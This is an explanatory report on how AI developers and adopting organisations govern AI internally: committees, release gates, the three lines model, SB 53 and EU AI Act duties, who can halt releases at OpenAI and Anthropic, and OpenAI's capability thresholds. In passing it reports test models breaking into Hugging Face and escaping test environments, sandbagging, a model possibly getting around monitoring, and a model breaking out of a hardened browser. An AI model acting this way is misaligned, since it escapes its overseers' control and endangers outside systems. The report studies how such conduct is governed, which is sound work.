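# AI governance inside companies that build AI and organisations that use it, and whether it changes outcomes

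## What internal AI governance consists of, and what pushes developers and adopters

Internal AI governance is the set of roles, rules, reviews and records through which an organisation decides how to build or use AI. Some of it is required by law, and some is adopted by managers for their own reasons. It is practised by both developers and adopters. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models and release them or use them themselves. Adopters are organisations outside the technology industry, such as hospitals, banks, or retailers that use software to sort job applications, and they buy most of their AI systems from others.

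A developer must judge whether a new model has abilities that could do serious harm, and what to do about them before the public gets it. An adopter must judge whether a product already on the market will work for its own patients, borrowers or staff. The arrangements they use for this overlap a good deal:

- A committee of senior people from several departments decides which AI work may go ahead, and on what conditions.
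- A release gate is a point that a model or system may not pass until named people have approved it on stated evidence.
- An AI inventory is a register of the AI systems an organisation uses, with an owner for each and often a risk tier, the class that fixes how much review a use gets.
- Local validation is a test of a bought system on the adopter's own data and users before anyone relies on it.
- An audit compares practice with rules; internal auditors are staff who work independently of the teams they examine and report to the board, while external auditors come from an outside body and apply stated criteria.
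- Incident reporting carries news of failures from the people who notice them to people who can act.

Developers combine many of these into a safety framework, a published set of rules that links dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as access limits, monitoring or training a model to refuse. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the rules require stronger safeguards. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to show how it meets new legal duties; its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its own practice. Under the new framework, staff test a model before deployment against tiers of danger in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above the level the company accepts, it holds the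 model back until it has added more safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would stop holding, drawing on recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group. A separate plan covers incidents, and the company reassesses the framework at least every twelve months. This is OpenAI's own account. The company decides what level of risk is acceptable and ultimately relies on "holistic judgment" to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

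### The three lines

The usual template for dividing these jobs is the "three lines" model, which comes from older industries, above all finance. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, publishes the model, and bank regulators began to recommend it after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how it would work in an AI company. The first line is the teams that build the product, which are responsible for the risks they create. A research lead answers for one project, a manager for a wider area, and the chief technology officer or chief scientist for everything. The second line is a risk function with its own expertise, which helps the first line and also checks and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board.

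Suppose a hospital buys software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans. The radiology department is the first line, so it decides how doctors use the flags and tracks the strokes the software misses. The clinical risk team is the second line. It asks for the miss rate and objects if it is too high. Internal audit checks whether radiology recorded the misses and whether the risk team looked at them.

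The third line exists because the second is still part of management. The head of risk usually answers to the same chief executive as the people who want to launch. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) adds a further check, in which the audit committee is expected to examine whether the three lines work, with an external auditor if it needs one.

The European Union's Code of Practice for developers has since adopted much the same design under other names. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer on the Code. The draft assigns oversight to the board and ownership to executives, and its support and assurance roles correspond roughly to the second and third lines. OpenAI's arrangements fit the pattern loosely. The directors of its Irish subsidiary oversee risk for EU purposes, and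 the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board sees material changes to the company's framework. Legal and compliance reviews, which the three lines model would place in the second line, check that the risk functions follow the framework.

Schuett collects criticisms of the three lines model, most of which come from its use in banks. First-line staff have historically had reason to put profit ahead of caution. Risk staff work closely with them and can adopt their attitudes, often lack the skill to contest a technical claim, and see only what the first line chooses to show them. With several layers responsible, each may also assume that another has caught a risk. The lack of skill probably matters more at a developer than at a bank, since few people outside the research teams can tell whether a test for, say, deception by an AI model was any good.

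Many organisations have adopted the model, but there is little evidence on whether it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%, and 96% among financial institutions. These are process measures, which count governance activity. Schuett found no high-quality study of outcomes, meaning the things governance is supposed to change, such as errors, incidents or people harmed. The closest research was on internal audit alone. One survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany compared audited with unaudited units of the same company and found that managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. The sample was small, and the survey measured only perceived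 risk.

Some of the gap in the evidence is hard to avoid, because researchers can't easily assign companies at random to have a risk department, and firms that say they follow the model have built quite different things. Schuett thinks how a company implements the lines matters more than whether it has them. In 2022 neither the big technology companies nor the AI labs seemed to have adopted the model, although the big companies appeared to have internal audit. The case for using it in AI therefore rests mainly on the argument that people should not be the only judges of risks they profit from.

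### What each side stands to lose

How hard people in these lines push depends partly on what their organisation would lose in an accident, which differs between developers and adopters.

Developers compete for revenue and for a small pool of researchers, and both pressures encourage early release. A developer that releases a model a month after a rival may lose customers for good, and researchers tend to want their work released. But much of the harm a powerful model could do would fall on people who never bought it, such as hospital patients if criminals used the model to shut down the hospital's computers.

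Adopters are more directly exposed to AI failures than developers are. A wrong diagnosis harms the hospital's own patient, and regulators in medicine and banking can investigate. Other pressures work against caution. Adopters often buy AI to save labour, and having people carefully check every output uses up the labour it was supposed to save. Adopters also depend on vendors. A hospital usually cannot inspect a product's model or the data behind it, so it has to judge the product by its results.

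The following example, in which all figures are invented, shows how much developers and adopters can differ. A developer is considering a four-week safety review before a release, and a hospital is considering testing a purchased system on its own records.

| Invented figures | Developer's review | Hospital's test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check | $800 million in delayed sales | $100,000 |
| Size of the possible loss | $50 billion | $5 million |
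| Cut in the chance of that loss | 2 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Expected loss avoided, for everyone | $1 billion | $250,000 |
| Share of the loss the organisation bears | 20% | 80% |
| Expected loss avoided, for the organisation | $200 million | $200,000 |
| Organisation's gain after cost | −$600 million | +$100,000 |
| Gain after cost, counting everyone | +$200 million | +$150,000 |

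Both checks are worth doing if one counts everybody's losses. Only the hospital's pays for the organisation that has to carry it out. In general, a check pays for itself when

s × Δp × L > C,

where L is the size of the loss, Δp the cut in its probability, s the share that the organisation bears and C the cost of the check. The hospital's test pays as long as the hospital bears more than 40% of the loss. The developer would have to bear more than 80%.

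A selfish developer could still choose to do some review. It would spend up to $200 million on one that achieved the same cut in risk, but at these prices that buys only a week, so the pressure is towards short reviews. The cost also depends on what rivals do. Part of the $800 million is business that moves to a competitor during the four weeks, and most of that part would disappear if every developer had to wait as long. If the cost fell to $150 million, the review would be worthwhile even for a firm that bears only a fifth of the loss, so a common rule can change behaviour without any fine.

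This calculation is misleading in several ways, though. It leaves out damage to the developer's reputation. A developer whose model caused a disaster would lose customers and investors, on top of paying its share of the victims' losses through lawsuits. If the accident would also wipe out $30 billion of the firm's own business, its stake rises from $10 billion to $40 billion, and cutting the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points is then worth $800 million, the same as the price of the review. The calculation also leaves out pressure from staff. Researchers who think a release is reckless can resign or go public, which makes rushing riskier for the developer than the table shows, although staff who own shares may want the release to go ahead.

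The 20% liability share also varies in practice, because courts and legislatures decide how much of the damage a company must pay for, victims have to prove what caused it, and no firm can pay out more than it has. A sales department can estimate the cost of a month's delay fairly well, but nobody can measure a 2-percentage-point change in the chance of something that has never happened, so the cost of delay is likely to carry more weight in a meeting.

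Adopters can skip worthwhile tests because they never see some of the harm their software causes. When software misses a tumour, the patient may come back sicker a year later, and nobody connects the two events. If the hospital's managers believe that a test would cut the risk by 1 point when the truth is 5, they expect $40,000 of benefit from a test that costs $100,000, and they skip it. An employer that screens applicants with software has even less reason to test, because a good candidate who is wrongly rejected bears most of the loss and goes elsewhere, and the employer never learns of the mistake. In the formula, such an adopter is much more like the developer than the hospital.

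### What the law now requires

**Developers.** California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the main American law on internal governance at AI developers. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, how it reviews safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, and how its internal governance ensures that these processes are carried out. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries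 of its risk assessments. It can do this in a system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests and their results.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, faces lighter rules. Developers do not have to publish a report on a model that outsiders cannot use. Instead, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow. For example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Large developers must also give staff who work on these risks an anonymous channel for warnings, and must update directors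 on those warnings each quarter.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, too little to justify the review by itself when compared with the $800 million in the invented example. The statute can do more by making it illegal for a company to break its own published framework and by letting outsiders learn what the company promised. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the means to check them. The report lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

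In the EU, duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the most capable models, the EU's AI Act adds duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet these added duties, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer that signs must write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, assign the roles of oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, and send regulators a report on each model before release. The Code is stricter than SB 53 in that signatories may proceed with development or release only when they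 have judged the risks acceptable, though they write the criteria for that judgment themselves.

The AI Act calls organisations that adopt AI systems "deployers" and reserves most of their duties for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots as examples. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the vendor's instructions, assign human oversight to competent people with real authority, and monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them,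 and deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to make a decision about them.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

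Some obligations already bind adopters. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned a short list of practices, including emotion recognition at work. Organisations must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though since July 2026 they no longer have to guarantee a particular level. Many of the other obligations come from sector rules and older general laws. Data protection law requires an impact assessment for risky processing of personal data. Banks have their own governance rules, and following them will count as meeting the Act's monitoring duty once that duty takes effect.

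The postponement also affects systems that adopters buy now. The duties apply to a high-risk system already in use before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that installs CV-sorting software this winter and doesn't significantly change its design may never have to meet the duties.

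## Who has the authority to stop a release or a deployment

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies who must be able to stop a release. Developers decide this for themselves, and organisations that use AI have much the same freedom. The choice matters most when people disagree, for instance when the testers want another month but the sales team has already promised customers a date.

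### Advice, vetoes and accountable people

A safety committee can have the power to block a release or only to advise on it. Advice leaves the decision with executives, who know what a delay would cost and have to answer for it. Advising is also quick, and members may object more freely when their objection can't stop a release by itself. But executives can ignore the advice, and a developer that bears only part of the harm from an accident will sometimes have reason to ignore it.

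A hypothetical example shows when a veto would help. Suppose a committee objects to a release because it might cause an accident, and such objections are right 30% of the time. Delaying the release would cost the company $100 million and prevent any accident. Counting everyone's losses, the delay is worthwhile if the accident would cost more than about $333 million, because 30% of that is $100 million. But if the company would bear only a fifth of the loss, it gains from the delay only if the accident would cost more than about $1.67 billion. A veto would help between those two figures, where an executive who considered only the company's losses would overrule an objection that ought to stand.

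Committees with a veto can also block releases that should go ahead. Members who would be blamed for an accident but never for a delay might block a release worth $100 million because it carries a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, even though the expected loss is only $10 million. A veto also affects what teams do before the committee meets. Teams that need its consent have reason to bring it evidence early, but they may also learn to describe projects in ways that avoid its review.

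Companies can also choose between giving this authority to executives and giving it to independent directors. Executives see test results as they come in and can meet within the hour, but their pay and reputation often depend on the launch. Independent directors have less at stake, and their board can usually dismiss the chief executive, but they work part-time and mostly see what management shows them. A common compromise is to let executives decide and allow directors to overrule them.

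Responsibility can also rest with one officer or with a group. With a single accountable officer, nobody can assume that somebody else was checking, and staff know whom to call at night. Anthropic's safety framework of October 2024 came close to this design by giving deployment decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share them with the board before going ahead. But one person is easier to pressure or replace than a committee, and has narrower expertise. An organisation can get some of the advantages of both by letting any one of several people stop a system but requiring several to agree before it restarts.

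### A disputed release at OpenAI

At OpenAI, an internal group advises on releases and the chief executive decides. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, can overrule the decision. The business has been a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) since October 2025.

Suppose tests suggest a new model can break into well-defended computer systems, and some staff doubt the safeguards will hold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can ask for more tests of the safeguards, or it can recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards. Its chair makes the final decision on what it recommends.

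The recommendation then goes to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, who makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, since the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the chair and members to one-year terms, so it can decline to reappoint anyone who objects too often. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, recommends that OpenAI end leadership's ability to override the group. That might not change much while the chief executive still picks the group's members.

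If Altman rejects an objection to a release, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can still act on it. When OpenAI restructured, it signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), who agreed in return not to oppose the restructuring. Under the memorandum, the committee can require further safeguards and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This matters because thresholds cover only dangers that someone anticipated. OpenAI (2025) had already described, in February of that year, a power to delay releases, so the memorandum largely turned an existing power into a promise to a public authority. OpenAI must now notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes over the agreement.

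Other terms are meant to keep the committee independent. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only its mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the information given to the board. Within a year, at least one other foundation director had to be off the company's board. Delaware's attorney general set the same condition, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that under the deal the committee is expected to have a "pretty active role".

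It is less clear what happens if the committee does nothing. Under the Preparedness Framework the board may "reverse" a decision, so a release goes ahead unless directors notice a problem and act in time. Under the memorandum, the committee will get an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, to be set out in a contract between the foundation and the company. If that means each major release needs the committee's consent, the company has to persuade the directors before it can go ahead. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions the right covers.

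Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The public does not know when or why it requested the delays. Staff can also trigger a delay themselves, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

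The committee's capacity is more doubtful. Its members are part-time directors, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Until September 2026, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board that month and became a non-voting observer at the company. His appointment appears to meet the attorneys general's condition, but most of the overlap between the two boards remains. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

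The power to stop a release may also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened without anyone having to approve a release. The committee's general remit covers model development as well as deployment, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments. After the incident OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A new version could specify whether the committee must approve releases, and whether it can also halt models that OpenAI is still training or testing.

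### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October 2026 and listed on 19 November.

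If the same disputed model were at Anthropic, the trustees would have no evident power to halt the release themselves. But four directors they appointed could outvote the other three, and the board of a Delaware company can normally overrule its chief executive. If those four declined to act, the trustees could replace them, though that would probably take longer than the dispute.

All of this assumes that the dispute reaches the board. Stokel-Walker writes that it isn't clear from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. Anthropic may well have internal rules on this, but investors and the public have not seen them and so cannot hold the company to them.

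There are also doubts about how firmly the trust controls the board. The founders helped select the initial trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the company's mission or compromise the trustees' independence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and can overrule the trust if employees side with them. The trust would take control only once enough founders had left. Mowshowitz also sees the trust as a body for good governance in general, with no particular focus on AI safety. If the founders are more cautious than ordinary shareholders, their votes protect the company from investors who want faster releases, but that protection depends on the founders' judgment.

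### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Less is known about who can stop a release at the other large American developers. The Future of Life Institute reviewed public documents and company survey answers up to June 2026 and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of executives. The institute recommends that the company appoint an executive risk officer and establish clear decision-making authority.

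The institute found no procedure at xAI for making a deployment decision when a model crosses a threshold. Somebody there can presumably stop a release, but nobody is required to consider doing so after a bad test result. Meta's safety framework is more detailed than it used to be, but the company has no mechanism for auditing it, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the people who approve releases follow it. The institute campaigns for stricter safety rules, and companies may have arrangements they do not publish. But an employee who wanted to challenge a launch at one of these companies could not learn from the public documents who makes the final decision.

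### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was chief executive again and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

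An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to Altman's dismissal, although people often remember the episode as a fight over AI safety. Stokel-Walker notes that the details remain contested. The crisis showed that a board's legal power depends on other people's cooperation, though, given the review's finding, it did not test whether directors could stop a dangerous model. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff work for a successor. That limited their power because an AI company's value lies largely in its researchers, who can leave, and in the computing power that investors pay for.

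Delaying one model is easier to defend than removing a chief executive, because nobody loses a job, the company can reverse the decision, and the safety team may support it. On this view, OpenAI's committee can use its power more easily today than the 2023 board could, even though the board had more formal power. Anthropic's trust is more exposed to the problem that defeated OpenAI's directors, because its main power is to replace board members. If Mowshowitz is right about the share structure, Anthropic's employees could help defeat the trust by voting, without threatening to leave.

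A board can prepare for such a confrontation by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify a halt and by keeping a written record of warnings. It can also explain its reasons to staff on the day it acts. OpenAI's directors gave only a brief public explanation, which left employees and investors to guess the rest.

### AI committees in hospitals, banks and other adopters

Organisations that use AI decide whether to start using a product and, later, whether to switch it off. Many give the first decision to an AI committee, which needs members with different expertise. In a hospital considering stroke-detection software, clinicians can judge whether staff would catch the software's errors. A data scientist can assess whether the vendor's test results will probably hold for local patients, and IT staff can check where the scans would go. Lawyers and privacy staff review legal duties, and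 a buyer negotiates the contract. A bank would add people who check its financial models and know lending law. The chair should be senior enough to refuse a head of department, since most proposals come from departments that have already found a product they like.

The natural owner of the system is the head of the department that uses it. For the stroke software, this is the head of radiology, who should be able to suspend it without waiting for a committee meeting. The committee should not own the system, because it meets once a month and can't watch a product every day. The IT department often installs the product, but it would be a poor owner because its staff would see only that the software was running, not that it had missed a stroke.

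Even a well-chosen owner may be unable to change how the system behaves. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) describes adopters that remain accountable for results while the vendor controls the model, its data and its updates. If the vendor changes the stroke software and it begins to miss more strokes, the hospital must answer to its patients, but it cannot restore the old version and can only switch the software off.

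The hospital may also find it hard to switch the software off. If it has cut its night shift because the software sorts the scans, stopping the software could leave urgent scans waiting until morning. To be able to stop it, the hospital therefore needs enough staff to work without it and a procedure they have practised. The contract can also require notice of updates, access to logs, and the option to keep an earlier version for a time. Developers need the technical means to stop a model as well. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system the company built for its research computers that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

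Frimpong argues more broadly that more regulation can leave organisations with less control over AI. They respond to new rules by adding committees and compliance staff, which spreads authority across departments and slows decisions. Some of these bodies exist mainly for show, such as advisory committees with no veto. An AI lending system, for example, might involve technology, compliance, legal, data and operations teams, with nobody clearly in charge of stopping it.

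Frimpong does not test this theory. The part about vendors is convincing, but the claim about regulation is more doubtful, because rules can also strengthen the person who wants to stop a system. Once the EU's duty to suspend a high-risk system that poses a risk takes effect, a head of radiology will be able to cite it to a finance director who objects to the cost.

### Evidence from banks

No study seems to have compared AI developers or adopters by who can stop a deployment and then measured the harm that followed. The closest evidence comes from banks, which have had chief risk officers and risk committees for much longer. The best-known study is Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013).

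Researchers built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at about 70 of the largest listed bank holding companies in the United States. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its independent directors had banking experience. The researchers used pay as a rough sign of the risk officer's standing, reasoning that a chief executive would find it harder to ignore a well-paid one.

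Ellul and Yerramilli compared the index with tail risk, the risk of rare but very large losses. They measured it by the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better operating and share-price performance during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

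The study measures outcomes, which makes it stronger than a survey of how many banks have a risk committee. But nobody assigned risk officers to banks at random. A cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and make safer loans, in which case the officer's authority might explain little. Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for differences that never change, such as a long-standing culture of caution, but not for a new chief executive who strengthens the risk department and cuts risky lending in the same year. The index measures the status of risk staff rather than whether they could veto a particular loan or trade.

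The analogy with AI has further limits. Share prices reflect losses to a bank's own investors, so the study links strong risk functions to protection for shareholders. A risk officer who served only an AI developer's shareholders would have less reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Banks also have long records of losses to estimate risk from, while a developer deciding whether a model could help somebody build a weapon has almost none. The comparison works better for adopters that count their errors, such as a lender whose software misjudges borrowers. For developers, it modestly supports the idea that the rank and independence of risk staff matter, but it can't show whether they need a veto.

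### Signs that a committee lacks power

A committee that has never refused a proposal may lack the authority to do so, but the absence of refusals means little until the committee has reviewed many cases. If a sound committee would refuse 5% of proposals, it would still have a 36% chance of refusing none of the first 20, and about a 5% chance of refusing none of the first 60. A hospital committee might review 60 proposals within a couple of years. A developer that makes a handful of major releases a year would need a decade or more, so its committee's record of refusals is a poor test of its authority.

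Outsiders can learn more from delays and conditions than from refusals, because they are more common. Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee held up more models by asking for information than by formally requesting a delay. A useful record would show what each proposal looked like when it arrived, what the committee asked for, and whether the team did it before launch. It would also list every case in which an executive overruled the committee, with written reasons. If a committee's minutes contain only approvals and thanks, its members may be doing their substantive work in private conversations or not doing it at all.

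The dates on a committee's papers are easy to check and are good evidence of whether it can stop a launch. A reviewer can compare when the evidence was ready, when the committee received it, and when the company committed itself to customers. If the commitment regularly comes first, the committee is approving decisions that others have already made. Members who receive a 200-page test report the evening before a launch cannot review it properly, and if the company has already announced the date, a delay will also embarrass it publicly.

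Who sits on the committee also matters. A director who serves on both a company's board and the body that checks it has to overrule colleagues, and sometimes their own earlier vote, to stop a release. Business ties can also make it harder to object. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who joined both of OpenAI's boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Directors with such ties may still stand firm, and those who know the company well may ask better questions. The risk is greater when the committee also has no staff of its own, because its members then depend on the people they are supposed to check for all their information.

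A drill can test whether an organisation is able to stop a system in practice, which the records can't show. Someone asks, without warning and outside office hours, for a low-stakes system to be switched off. The person on duty may know who has the authority to give that order and how to carry it out, or the request may pass between IT, the vendor and a manager on holiday while the system keeps running.

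## How developers set danger thresholds and review a model before release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges a model against thresholds that the company wrote before the model existed. The thresholds are in the Preparedness Framework, and the latest published version appears to be version 2, dated 15 April 2025. According to Axios, most of the text dates from 2023, and OpenAI is rewriting it now that its models are approaching or reaching the most dangerous levels it describes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains and monitors models from training through to release.

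### Choosing the risks and writing the thresholds

OpenAI tracks a dangerous ability only if it meets five criteria, and three areas qualify. Tests must be able to measure the ability, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm. The harm must be severe, which means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in that way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

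| Area | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known weapons | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cyberattack | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
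| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

OpenAI's criteria exclude several abilities. The company stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Persuasion now appears as "harmful manipulation" in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers legal duties and counts any incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation. It studies several other abilities only as "research categories", without High or Critical thresholds. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could. Requiring that an ability be measurable keeps the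 thresholds usable, but it leaves sandbagging without a threshold of its own.

Under the cybersecurity threshold, a model with tools is Critical if it can produce, without human guidance, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many well-defended critical systems. A zero-day exploit is a working way to use a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so tests on known flaws cannot establish whether a model meets the threshold.

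OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence on Astra, the first model the company placed at this level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

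This is direct evidence that Astra could exploit unknown flaws, but weaker evidence that it could do so in "many" systems, since the published examples come from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI inferred that the ability would carry over to other software. That inference erred on the side of caution, but a developer in a hurry could have cited the lack of evidence from other software to argue that its model was still only High.

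### Why High applies at release and Critical applies earlier

Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High makes an existing danger worse, mostly through the people who use it. Criminals can't use a model that only OpenAI's staff can access, so most safeguards against misuse can wait until release. The framework requires stronger security during development because someone could still steal the model. A model rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI deploys it internally at large scale, because it might be able to get around the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk.

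A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, and a theft, a malicious employee or the model's own actions could cause a disaster before any customer had used it. Under the framework, the company must therefore have safeguards during development, regardless of its release plans, and must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, apparently before finishing the update, though it had by then tightened its controls and paused some of the work.

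Even below the Critical threshold, a review tied to release can miss risks that arise during training and testing. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in testing, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring every training and test run in which models could use tools. By the end of September it wanted developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation, as an aspiration for now.

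### From test results to a published decision

Staff first decide whether a model needs a review. Every frontier model planned for release needs one, and so does an AI agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only employees will use it. An existing model needs another review if the company changes the conditions of use enough to make the old reports unreliable, for example by letting customers retrain it. Smaller versions of a model that tested below High usually don't need one.

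The testers then test how much a determined attacker could get from the model. They use a version that almost never refuses, on its highest settings, with the best available supporting software. They run automated tests first, and set in advance the score on each test that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages from the first idea to release of the agent, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. If the advisory group needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to draw out dangerous abilities.

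The test results go to the group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more research. Some tests can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above one. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It announced 25 days later that the model had reached that level.

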